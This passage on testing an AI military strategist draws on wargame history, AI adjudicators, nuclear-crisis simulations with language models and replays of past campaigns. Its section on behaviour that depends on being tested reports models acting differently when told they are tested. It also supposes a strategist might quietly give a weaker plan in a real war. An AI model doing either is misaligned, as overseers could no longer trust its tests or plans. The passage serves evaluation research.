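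Several of the same officers had learned from a game only months before. In September 1941, Captain Kanji Ogawa, a former naval attaché in Washington, played the American side in a wargame of the attack on Pearl Harbor. He broke up both waves and sank two Japanese carriers. The staff accepted the result and changed the fleet's route to make detection less likely.

Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million US wargame, tested a new concept for winning wars quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing a Middle Eastern enemy, sank most of the American fleet on the first day. The umpires refloated it so that other training could continue, then restricted Van Riper's moves, at one point forbidding his air defences to oppose a landing. He eventually stepped down.

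Van Riper said the organisers had promised free play and then scripted the game to get the result they wanted. The organisers said he had exceeded his role, and senior officials denied any improper influence. B.B. Bell, who commanded the American side, defended Van Riper's methods. Hanson accepts that umpires may sometimes restart a game to meet its other aims, but only if they record the first result and why they set it aside.

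The same rule would protect a trial of an AI strategist. If umpires restart a game that the AI has lost, the loss should stay in the AI's record. The umpires should not work for the system's developer or sponsor, and ideally should not know which side the AI is playing.

### AI adjudicators

A trial with thousands of games needs a machine to adjudicate most of them. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how consistent AI judges are. He took 378 player actions from nine games of a scripted exercise and kept the die roll for each action fixed. Different judges set the number each roll had to reach, so any change in the result came from the judge.

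Rerunning the same AI judge changed 3 to 6 per cent of results when a rulebook set the number and the AI could only adjust it, and 14 to 16 per cent when the AI set the number itself. If a campaign depends on three independent rulings, rerunning the judge would change at least one of them 9 to 17 per cent of the time with the rulebook, and 36 to 41 per cent without it.

A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the reversals went both ways and mostly cancelled out in the overall pass rate. The number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279. In 1,511 individual rulings, no judge ever chose the option to say it was unsure.

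Some of the exercise's published findings were more fragile than others. One depended on 15 rulings, and every rerun of a judge changed how often it appeared. Another depended on 190 rulings and changed in only one game in one rerun. An evaluator can also count the rulings behind a claim such as "the AI beat the staff". Epstein had no correct answers to compare with, so he measured consistency, not accuracy. His results come from only nine games of one exercise, and he calculated his main margins of error from those nine games, not from the 378 actions.

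In NATO's first AI-enabled wargame experiment, in November 2025, AI played a whole game alone. It produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the AI's adjudication improved significantly in a later phase with structured rules, but gives no figures.

Compton and colleagues would keep human umpires because players can argue with them, but tend to accept a computer's ruling without question. They suggest simulating likely engagements before the game to give the umpires tables of probable results. In a large trial, an evaluator could have software apply these tables and leave the few rulings that decide a game to human umpires.

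### Language models as players

Researchers have tested language models in several kinds of military game. The models they tested are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current skill, but tests of newer systems will have the same design problems.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They acted at the same time, choosing from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Sometimes an "accident" replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action had changed knew about the accident.

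Claude Sonnet 4 won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini 3 Flash won 4. The ranking depended on whether the scenario had a deadline. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, while GPT-5.2 won none of four without a deadline and six of eight with one. An evaluator who tested only scenarios without deadlines would have chosen Claude over GPT-5.2, which did better under a deadline.

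The samples are small, however. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline. If each model was going to win three of the six games regardless of the deadline, chance alone would produce such a clean split one time in ten. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. This finding matters more than the ranking if a government wants advice on ending a war.

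Short wargames can also understate the danger of an AI strategist. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 crisis simulations with three models, in which an index of expected harm to civilians rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. All three models attacked civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90.

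*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a much larger set of problems, 136 anonymised scenarios from conflicts since 1945. It scored each answer for decision quality, from 0 to 1, and for compliance with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Its decision quality was 0.95 when the forces were nearly equal and 0.76 when one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one. It complied with the law in 92 per cent of the cases where a legal limit applied, while the three smallest models complied in 31 to 39 per cent. GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer 18 per cent of the scenarios.

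WARBENCH has no opponent who responds, and it reduces large wars to local engagements, so it tests tactical judgement more than campaign planning. Its scoring also has a conflict of interest, because the three language models that served as judges were among the nine being tested. They applied checklists written by military law experts, and they finished first, second and fourth. They may simply have been strong models, but Epstein cites research showing that AI judges tend to favour their own writing, and using judges that were not being tested would have removed this doubt.

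### Behaviour that depends on being tested

All these methods assume that an AI strategist will plan in a war as it planned in the games. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that adding one sentence made a large difference to how willing models said they were to start a war. He asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, which covered every combination of high and low chances of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, for 12,800 ratings in total.

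The sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings for 17 of the 20 models, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. An evaluator who saw only the ratings from the test would have misjudged both how readily the models would start a war and why.

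Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. A wargame would rarely include such a blunt announcement, but a capable system may still recognise a game from its invented country names or unusually tidy intelligence reports.

An AI strategist trained to avoid causing harm might also produce a weaker plan for a real war than it did in the games, without disclosing it. If the plan were opaque, reviewers would have little chance of noticing.

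Chupilkin recommends varying whether the system is told that it is being tested. An evaluator could present the same scenario as a test, as a training exercise and as routine staff work, then compare the plans. Similar plans would be reassuring, although the system might be reacting to a cue the evaluator had not thought to vary. No version can fully imitate a real war, because a system with access to current news and intelligence could detect whether its country was fighting one.

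## The US Navy's interwar wargames and Fleet Problems

The US Navy between the world wars left the fullest record of peacetime tests that can be checked against a later war. It expected to fight Japan across the Pacific with carriers, submarines and aircraft that no navy had yet used in such a war. It tested its ideas in wargames at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, from 1919 to 1941, and in 21 large exercises at sea, called Fleet Problems, from 1923 to 1940. It then fought Japan in the Pacific as expected, so historians can compare the tests with the real campaigns.

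### How the Newport games worked

In *The Blue Sword*, Vlahos (1980) counts 318 games with surviving records. Of the 136 that covered campaigns, 127 had Japan as the enemy. The senior class of 1932 spent 304 of its 326 days on gaming.

A campaign began on charts. Students formed an American and a Japanese staff, separated by a screen. Each staff wrote orders and drew its ships' tracks on tracing paper, and only the umpires saw both sets. When the fleets met, play moved to a tiled floor, where eight inches represented a sea mile and each move represented three minutes. Under the rules, a battleship could take 15 to 20 hits from 14-inch shells before sinking, and a cruiser could take three to five. Working out the battleships' gunfire for one move took 45 calculations. In *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a recorded Hoover Institution discussion, Jon Scott Logel, a professor of wargaming at the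 college, says that three minutes of play could take 57 minutes to adjudicate.

The adjudication was mostly rigid, so the results depended on the numbers in the rules. In the same discussion, the naval historian Norman Friedman describes how Admiral William Sims, the college's president, overstated the power of British guns to show that the 1922 treaty limiting the size of navies was a bad deal for the United States. With the correct figures, the American fleet did better than the British.

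The Newport rules also left out lucky hits, so no ship in a game could blow up as the British battlecruiser *Hood* did in 1941, within minutes of meeting the *Bismarck*. Leaving out luck makes it easier to compare tactics, but it also removes sudden disasters from the games.

Each year ended with a "Big Game" that lasted about a month. Friedman writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that it usually played out all or part of the Navy's then-current plan for a war with Japan.

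### Free play at sea

The Navy tried many of the same ideas with real ships in the Fleet Problems, each of which Nofi (2010) describes in *To Train the Fleet for War*. Commanders received a mission and chose how to carry it out. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Fleet Problems Offer Opportunities* (2018), written when the Navy revived the exercises, explains how they differ from ordinary training. In a traditional anti-submarine exercise, submarines act as targets inside a set area. In a Fleet Problem, a carrier group has to launch an air strike by a certain time in waters full of hostile submarines, which are only one of the problems it has to deal with.

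The Navy could not afford to send out everything a war would need, so it used "constructive forces", in which one ship stood for several. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Nofi's history also stresses the critiques that officers held after each exercise.

Exercises at sea exposed problems with weather, fuel and machinery that wargames could not, but they cost so much that organisers could not let them end without a fight. Friedman contrasts this with a game from the year after the 1933 Big Game, in which the American fleet had to reach Soviet territory by a northern route. Japanese submarines waited off Pearl Harbor to see which way the fleet went, but American depth charges drove them off. The Japanese commander then formed a line of cruisers that was too short and searched for the fleet for several weeks of game time. The players learned how easily a fleet can disappear in the Pacific, without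 thousands of sailors having to spend weeks at sea as they would have in a real exercise.

Findings moved between the games and the fleet mainly because the same people worked on both. Logel writes for the Hoover Institution that the college's staff umpired the Fleet Problems and also served as war planners in Washington. According to Friedman, the War Plans Division accepted only officers who had been through the games and also received reports of the games.

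The games also affected ship design. When the Navy asked how it should use carriers, the college's president replied with figures from the 1930 games showing how often players had used them in each way. Friedman believes such answers shaped the next class of carriers.

### The carrier raid on Pearl Harbor in 1932

In February 1932 the Army and Navy rehearsed the recapture of Hawaii from an imaginary enemy in an exercise that ran alongside Fleet Problem XIII. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that 640 men stood in for an invasion force of 40,000. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell commanded the carriers *Saratoga* and *Lexington* and had to weaken the defenders' air force before the troops landed.

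The United States Fleet's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932) records the raid almost minute by minute. Yarnell approached at night through squalls and a rough sea. Before sunrise on Sunday 7 February, he launched about 150 planes from 40 miles off Oahu's northern tip. They attacked two airfields and an Army barracks, met little opposition, and all returned. However, one squadron had machine-gunned eleven bombers that turned out to be decoys.

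The umpires counted 26 of the attacking planes as lost, or more than one in six. When Japan attacked the same base in December 1941, it lost 29 of about 350 planes, or one in twelve. The conditions were different, but the comparison fits War Room's judgement that the umpires imposed heavy losses on the attackers and played down the damage ashore.

Yarnell then stayed near Oahu and raided it twice more. A submarine had already signalled that it had fired two torpedoes at the *Saratoga*, which the umpire ruled 19 per cent damaged. On 10 February the umpires ruled the ship's flight deck out of action. By that evening their rulings had left Yarnell with 52 planes, including only three of his more than 70 fighters. When the troops landed two days later with little air cover, the umpires ruled that they suffered heavy casualties.

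The exercise gave evidence that carriers could surprise Pearl Harbor but would suffer if they stayed to fight. Senior admirals concluded that the Navy needed more carriers and more ships to protect them. Major General Malin Craig, who commanded the landing force, concluded that landings required control of the air, and the Army's 1944 landing manual made this its first requirement. The guns, wagons and animals had taken more than seven and a half hours to get ashore, which was an argument for purpose-built landing craft.

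The exercise did much less for the defence of Pearl Harbor. Time's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* described the fleet and its mission to the public, yet Japanese carriers surprised the base on another Sunday morning nearly ten years later.

### The Big Game of 1933

The best evidence that a game changed a war plan comes from 1933, when students played out the Navy's plan to relieve the Philippines by sailing straight across the Pacific. Friedman calls this plan the "through ticket to Manila".

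Captain Wilbur Van Auken of the Naval War College's research department analysed the result in *Operations Problem IV-1933* (1933). Rear Admiral Ernest King, who later led the Navy through the Second World War, commanded the American side. The staff thought his own plan would not make an interesting game, so he agreed to try a route south of Japan's Pacific islands instead.

In the game, the American fleet left Hawaii on 30 November. It turned south suddenly the next day, and the Japanese side lost track of it for a week. On the night of 10 December the Japanese launched a massed torpedo attack, but the Americans changed course and only the cruisers fought. A second attack four nights later did far more damage.

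By then, three American battleships had sunk or could no longer make 10 knots. The Americans had also lost a carrier and more than 30 destroyers, and 12 heavy cruisers had sunk or were badly damaged. The Japanese had lost nearly three quarters of their destroyers, and 14 of their cruisers were casualties. Play stopped there, and each commander believed he had the stronger fleet. Friedman remembers the game as an American win, but Van Auken treated it as undecided.

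Van Auken was more interested in what would happen next. The damaged American ships were more than 3,200 miles from Pearl Harbor and had no repair base in the Philippines, so he expected to lose every ship with underwater damage. The Japanese could repair theirs at home. He also did not expect Manila to hold out more than two weeks.

Van Auken compared the fleet's losses with those in earlier games, back to 1927. The staff had raised the speed of the supply ships to 14 knots, from 10 or 11 in earlier games, to see whether a faster fleet would suffer less. Its losses were about the same. This agreement among the games is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used similar rules and American students always played the Japanese.

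Van Auken also checked whether the game's assumptions had favoured the plan. The game gave the American commander the entire Navy, trained and ready in Hawaii, while Van Auken thought that no more than half of it would really sail. The plan had run into trouble even with this advantage, which strengthens the case against it. But the game also let the Japanese commander direct ships 4,000 miles away by radio, and Van Auken admitted that without this the American fleet would probably have crossed undisturbed.

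According to Friedman, Van Auken's analysis went to the Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the Navy, who replaced the dash to Manila with a step-by-step advance through the islands. Army officers already knew that Manila would fall too soon, and at some point American codebreakers found that Japan was practising a good counter to the old plan, but Friedman credits only the game with changing the plan. Vlahos also treats the game as the turning point. In 1935 the players advanced by way of a base at Truk, in the Caroline Islands, and the 1939 game opened in the third year of a long war.

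Friedman adds that the Navy soon moved the college from the Chief of Naval Operations' office into its education system and stopped asking for its advice on new ships, for reasons he could not determine.

### What the tests foresaw and missed

The table compares what happened in the Pacific from 1941 to 1945 with what the games and exercises had covered.

| In the war | In the games and exercises | Verdict |
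|---|---|---|
| Advance from island to island | Standard in games after 1933 | Foreseen, and adopted as the plan |
| Huge landings supplied by sea | A 1929 game moved 450,000 men to the Philippines and used 137 oilers | Foreseen |
| Carriers as the main striking force | Aircraft filled a quarter of the rules, but the battleship's gun remained the decisive weapon | Partly foreseen |
| Carrier attack on Pearl Harbor | Yarnell's raid achieved surprise in 1932 | Demonstrated, but the base was still unready |
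| Japanese offensive across South-East Asia | Games usually began with an attack on the Philippines alone | Mostly missed |
| Night battles between small forces | Night attacks appeared in games, but the fleet neglected small-force tactics | Partly foreseen |
| Japan's long-range torpedo | Absent from the rules | Missed |
| Submarine war on merchant shipping | A couple of games explored it | Undervalued |
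| Kamikaze attacks | Players expected "fanatical bravery", but not suicide attacks | Missed |
| No decisive battle between lines of battleships | 71 of 106 tactical games included one, mostly against Britain | False alarm |

Most of the successes concern things the Americans controlled, such as their own route and supplies, while most of the failures concern Japan's choices and weapons. The island advance is barely a prediction, because the Navy fought that way partly as a result of the games. An evaluator of an AI strategist should expect a similar pattern, since wargame designers know their own forces much better than the enemy's.

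Night fighting is the hardest row to score. Friedman says that night torpedo attacks were almost automatic in the games, but Van Auken wrote in 1933 that the college had had few chances to study night actions. In *U.S. Navy Surface Battle Doctrine and Victory in the Pacific*, Hone (2009) explains that cruisers and destroyers practised attacking an enemy fleet at night, as a prelude to the main battle. The fleet left the tactics of smaller forces to individual commanders, which worked while ships trained together. In November 1942, however, commanders off Guadalcanal had to fight with hastily assembled forces and suffered severe losses.

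The rules could not include a Japanese torpedo that American intelligence did not know about, and this may have distorted the college's advice on ship design. When the Navy asked whether heavy cruisers should carry torpedoes, the college advised against it because most of the torpedoes in its games were still on board when the cruisers sank. Japan's heavy cruisers kept their torpedoes and used them to great effect in the night battles of 1942. The advice may still have been right for the United States, because its own torpedoes often failed to explode, but the games could not have shown that either.

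The Navy largely ruled out a submarine campaign against merchant ships because it might sink British vessels by mistake. Only about 3 per cent of the wargame rules dealt with submarines. Friedman found a couple of games in which submarines that gave warning before attacking were soon lost. He thinks these games would have interested Admiral Chester Nimitz, a former submarine commander who led the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant shipping that Japan lost in that war.

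Carrier tactics had a similar gap. For much of the period the Navy had only two large carriers. Hone notes that the Fleet Problems usually put them on opposite sides, so officers had little practice using several carriers together. Before radar, keeping carriers apart made some sense, because hiding was a carrier's best defence and two together were easier to find. During the war, radar and better control of fighters made it safer to group them.

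### Nimitz's remark

Nimitz gave the best-known verdict on the games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, quotes a lecture he gave at Newport in 1960. He said that so many people had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". A better-known version of the remark makes an exception for the kamikaze attacks. Logel says this version took its final form in 1962, after Nimitz and the college exchanged letters.

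If the remark means that the games predicted the war, the table contradicts it. After playing so many versions, the players would also have been hard to surprise. If each of the 127 campaign games against Japan independently had a 2 per cent chance of including a particular event by luck, the chance that at least one included it would be 92 per cent. Nobody at Newport had to state beforehand which versions were likely, so there are no probabilities to score.

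Schneider calls the remark part of a myth. She argues that the games mattered mainly because they trained a generation of officers who questioned assumptions and stayed in touch with the college. Logel also argues that they succeeded by developing "habits of mind", not by prediction. Both cite a talk Nimitz gave at the college on 2 December 1941, five days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. He praised the course for teaching officers to reason well and to act independently in support of a common plan.

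Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, agrees about the training but gives the games more credit as a way to test ideas. He calls the games' contribution to victory enormous and perhaps decisive, particularly through naval aviation and the revised war plan. Logel also accepts that the college's reports on the games influenced ship design, so the two differ mainly in emphasis.

The games' effects as a laboratory are easier to trace than their effects as training, because Van Auken's report still exists and the plan changed after it. The evidence that the games trained officers comes partly from individual careers. Raymond Spruance had specialised in cruisers but commanded carriers successfully at Midway, and Friedman credits the games with teaching Spruance what aircraft could do.

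The Navy's recovery after Guadalcanal is broader evidence. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works* accepts that the Navy's doctrine was flawed but argues that its officers found and corrected the faults faster than the Japanese did. In April 1943 Nimitz set up a board to revise the fleet's instructions. According to Hone, the resulting manuals gave ships that had never trained together a common way of fighting.

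Officers who had studied at Newport also held command during defeats. Husband Kimmel, a graduate, commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Richmond Kelly Turner, who had helped to run the games in the 1930s, commanded the landing force at Guadalcanal when Japanese cruisers surprised and sank four Allied heavy cruisers nearby in August 1942. The Navy had begun to promote officers on merit and send promising ones to the college, so some graduates would probably have done well without the games.

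### The Royal Navy as a comparison

Comparing the US Navy with a navy that played fewer games might show what difference the games made, and Friedman suggests the Royal Navy. Students at its naval college in the 1930s mostly heard lectures and wrote papers. They had one lecture on naval aviation and played one game, at the end of the course. Friedman connects this with the Royal Navy's wartime air record, which had some successes but was not outstanding overall. In his view, American officers who were not pilots understood aircraft much better than their British counterparts did.

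He also admits that his attempt to compare the two countries' games "didn't work terribly well". British games were so different that he was not sure he had understood them. The navies differed in other ways too. For most of the interwar period the Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft on British carriers, and Britain had to prepare to fight Germany and Italy as well as Japan.

Japan fits the argument less well. Friedman suspects that the Japanese navy, like the British, used games mostly to rehearse its own plan and check for what might go wrong, as in the game before Midway. Yet Japan began the war with the most powerful carrier force in the world. One-sided games may have hurt its planning, but they did not stop it from mastering the new technology. Nobody can isolate the effect of the games by comparing only three navies that differed in so many ways.

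### Testing a plan without training its users

The officers who tested the plans at Newport were also the ones who would have to change them in a war. When an AI strategist plays thousands of games against software, no officer gets that practice. If its plan fails in the first month of a war, the people who have to improvise may be less prepared than Spruance and his colleagues were. This matters most when the plan is opaque, because officers will find it harder to repair a plan if they never understood why it should work.

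An evaluator can recover some of the training by having officers play the enemy. Officers could also take over the AI's side after its plan has started to fail and try to save the campaign. Games with officers take much longer than games in which software plays both sides, so they would make up only a small share of the total.

The 1933 game is more encouraging about what a test can establish. Van Auken persuaded the Navy by pointing out that damaged ships would have nowhere to go for repairs, which anyone could check. From a low win rate, the Chief of Naval Operations would have learned that the plan was bad, but not what to do instead. Reviewers may be able to find such flaws even in an opaque plan, because they can see how it fails without knowing why the system expected it to succeed.

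The Navy's failures also suggest a way to test whether the AI strategist can adapt. Partway through a series of games, the evaluator could secretly give the enemy a torpedo with twice the expected range. The evaluator would record how many ships the system loses before it changes its plans, and compare those losses with those of a human staff facing the same surprise. The system would have to carry what it learned from one game to the next, as it would between battles in a real war. The test would need many different surprises, because developers could prepare the system for a single one. It would still miss surprises that nobody had thought of, as the games at Newport missed the kamikaze attacks.

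## Replaying past campaigns

Historians could check the Newport games only because the war the players rehearsed was eventually fought. In a historical replay, the war is already over, so the AI strategist has to plan as if the outcome were unknown.

### How a replay works

A replay of the American-led campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, for example, would have five steps:

1. Choose a date on which a headquarters had to commit itself to a plan, in a campaign that left good records on both sides.
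2. Assemble a packet of what that headquarters had on that date, such as intelligence reports, maps, weather forecasts and supply returns. Reports that later proved wrong stay in.
3. Have the AI strategist plan from the packet alone. A human staff does the same, for comparison.
4. Write down what each plan assumes about the enemy's position, strength and likely reactions.
5. Judge the plans. Reviewers check whether they are feasible, historians compare the assumptions with the enemy's own records, and a simulation estimates how each plan would have fared.

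### Leakage

If an AI strategist was trained on large amounts of text, that text probably included accounts of how the campaign ended. When knowledge of the outcome reaches a system that is supposed to plan without it, this is called leakage. In the 1991 Gulf War, the main American attack went around the Iraqis' western flank through open desert. If the AI strategist proposes the same move, the evaluator cannot tell whether it worked the move out or remembered it. Officers on the human staff may also remember the move.

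Researchers who test forecasting programs on past events have the same problem. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that even the choice of question can give away the answer. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A forecaster that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that she did not, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the tester already has an answer. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published test set had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10 per cent in another.

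The choice of campaign can also give away the outcome, because historians write most about dates when something dramatic happened. If the packet ends on a quiet Saturday at a naval base, a planner that infers it is probably in a replay will predict an air raid on Sunday. The evaluator should therefore include some dates when the feared attack never came.

Search tools also leak information about later events, even when they return only earlier pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Giving the planner a fixed packet of documents is therefore safer than letting it search an archive.

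Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a planner's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked knowledge moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from what it would otherwise have been to the truth. This reduces the squared error by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose that from the packet alone a planner would give a 40 per cent chance that the enemy reserve stays where it is, and it does stay. The squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth raises it to 70 per cent and cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09. Under this model, leakage distorts scores most where the outcome surprised people at the time and later writers covered it heavily, which is true of most famous campaigns.

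Auditors usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training ended. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their training ended, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, apparently because models know more about periods close to the end of their training. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage or skill, so the evaluator needs an outside reference, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the outcomes.

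### Disguised names and altered facts

The simplest remedy is to disguise the campaign. Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) did this in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, an early attempt to replay history with language models. Each model-driven agent ran one country in the summer of 1914. The researchers changed the countries' names and some minor facts, announced the assassination that set off the real crisis, and let the agents form alliances, mobilise and declare war. Over seven runs, agents using GPT-4 averaged 78 per cent for matching the historical alliances and 55 per cent for matching the declarations of war. Agents using the weaker GPT-3.5 averaged 43 and 8 per cent.

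To find out whether the agents were remembering the real war, Hua and colleagues restored the real names and told the agents to replicate history. All the models then scored 97 per cent on alliances, and the runs hardly differed. Hua and colleagues concluded that the disguise had worked. But they had changed the names and the instructions together, so a model might have recognised the disguised war and not repeated it because it hadn't been told to. Their sample profile of Britain describes a small island with large colonies and the world's strongest navy, which is easy to recognise under any name. Restoring only the names would have been a cleaner test.

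Hindsight can also enter through the briefing packet. The people who wrote the country profiles for the 1914 crisis knew how it ended, and they chose to mention Serbian nationalism and French resentment over lost territory. Original documents reduce this problem, but someone still has to choose which ones to include.

Altering important facts is a stronger defence. The evaluator could mirror the map and move the enemy's reserve to the open flank, so that the remembered plan would fail. But the real outcome would then be of little use for judging the AI's new plan.

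### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have instead trained models on data that excludes the outcome. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was trained on texts published up to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model with a cutoff at the end of 1930. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicts that a second world war is unlikely. An evaluator testing a planner on the situation in 1939 would want it to have similarly little information about the war that followed.

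These models are still too weak to plan a campaign. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about events from before their cutoffs. Talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5 per cent of the events, and TypewriterLM for 6.2 per cent. TypewriterLM scored 28 per cent on hard school science questions, compared with 52 per cent for a modern model about half its size.

A little text from after the cutoff date also gets into these models' training data. Talkie can state some details of the Second World War and that Germany was later divided. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to library records that dated every volume of a series by the year the series began.

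Other groups have used later cutoffs. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and reports that models with hindsight predicted share returns better, by a statistically significant margin. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of models without hindsight as a conservative lower bound on what a forecaster could achieve without leakage.

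The main drawback of testing an AI strategist with a date-limited model is that the model is a different system from the one the government owns. A good replay by a model trained only on text up to 1990 would be evidence about that model rather than the government's. The developer could retrain the government's design on older text, but the resulting model would have no information about the drones and satellites that today's planner has to use.

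The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposing the same idea in physics as a test of artificial general intelligence. Researchers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Physicists could check the answer against Einstein's equations and against observations. A campaign has no known right answer, because the plan the generals chose in 1991 was not necessarily the best one.

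### When the plan departs from history

If the AI strategist avoids the western desert and attacks along the coast, the records cannot show who would have won, because that attack never happened and they don't show how the Iraqis would have reacted to it. A simulation has to supply the result, and somebody has to validate the simulation for that use.

The Battle of 73 Easting shows how much work a replay takes, even for a small fight with excellent records. On 26 February 1991, three American cavalry troops advanced through a sandstorm and ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard near a map line called 73 Easting. They destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. Afterwards, the US Army and two defence research organisations reconstructed the minute-by-minute actions of each vehicle and infantry team, and built a computer simulation of the battle.

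In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) used simulations of this battle to study why American losses had been so low. He varied two Iraqi mistakes. The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind piles of sand instead of digging them into the ground, and their forward posts had failed to warn of the attack. He also varied two American technical advantages. Thermal sights let the American crews see through the sandstorm, and control of the air had driven many Iraqi crews out of their vehicles and into shelters. In one run he spread out the American formation, as a badly trained unit might have done.

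| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air control | Both (as in the real battle) | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air control | No warning only | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air control | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and air control | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Air control only | Both | 16 |
| Air control only | Poor positions only | 39 |
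| Neither | Both | 40 |
| Thermal sights and air control, but a strung-out formation | Both | More than 25 |

Biddle concluded that technology and skill had multiplied each other's effects. Correcting only one Iraqi mistake made little difference while the Americans had all their technology, but the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles when both were corrected.

The run based on the real battle came close to the real result, with two American losses instead of one. This is a weak check on the other runs, and it is weakest for the most striking one, which had almost 50 losses. Apart from the two mistakes, the simulated Iraqis had American-quality crews, far better than the real ones. Crew quality mattered little in the first run, because the Americans destroyed most of the Iraqi vehicles before they could fire back effectively. It mattered a great deal in the run with almost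 50 losses, where the Iraqis were ready and well hidden.

Small assumptions also changed the results. Biddle assumed that properly dug-in tanks could hide completely until they had a target. In the Army's own runs, the turrets always showed, and the results were much closer to those from Biddle's runs with one mistake corrected. He also kept the vehicles on their historical routes, so his runs leave out what an American commander might have done after losing the first ten.

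Other analysts who knew the same battles disagreed about the cause. Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) answers four of them. One, Daryl Press, argued that either skill or technology would have been enough, and pointed to US Marines with older equipment who had beaten off an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle replied that defending is easier than assaulting prepared positions, and that his simulations had tested the harder task. His reply therefore depends on how accurate the simulations were.

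A replayed campaign would contain dozens of such battles, and each would change the starting conditions of the next. Language models can generate an altered history with far less work, but there is less to check it against. *From Script to Stage* (2025) simulated the Cuban missile crisis with a President Kennedy who always took a hard line. The simulation ended in limited fighting, but no record can show whether that would have happened.

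*BattleAgent* (2024) had language models re-enact the medieval battles of Crécy and Agincourt. All three models correctly gave the French heavier casualties, but a model trained on accounts of those battles could reproduce that result from its training data. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026), in *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, object that such simulations give different results each time. Their own simulation, a scene between a warrior and a blacksmith, gives the same result on every run on identical hardware. This repeatability helps an auditor, but it doesn't show that the result is correct.

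### Gaps and errors in the record

Few campaigns have good records for both sides. Even for the 1991 Gulf War, estimates of Iraqi troop strength on the eve of the ground attack range from 183,000 to 547,000, according to Biddle. With 795,000 troops, the American-led coalition outnumbered the Iraqis by between 1.5 to one and 4.3 to one.

Databases of battles reduce each fight to a row of single figures, such as strengths and losses, which hide this uncertainty. Other entries may be wrong, as many were in the Correlates of War list of wars between states.

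Correcting a database can create a different problem for a replay by removing the figures people had at the time. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, an energy company that restated several years of earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original figures that investors saw. Similarly, the figure of 547,000 was the American command's own wartime estimate, and a later air power survey put the number at 200,000 to 220,000. A replay that uses the survey's more accurate range gives the AI strategist information the real commanders did not have.

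### What a replay can still test

A replay can expose gross errors without a simulated battle. Reviewers can see from the packet whether the plan sends tanks further than their fuel allows or leaves a supply port undefended.

A replay can also test how the AI strategist handles uncertain information. The enemy's position on the starting date does not depend on the new plan, so the evaluator can ask the strategist for probabilities about that position and check them against the enemy's records, provided leakage is under control. Forecasts of future events avoid leakage altogether. The evaluator can also rerun the plan with different enemy strengths. A plan for 1991 that worked only if the estimate of 547,000 enemy troops was right would have been a poor plan, regardless of the outcome.

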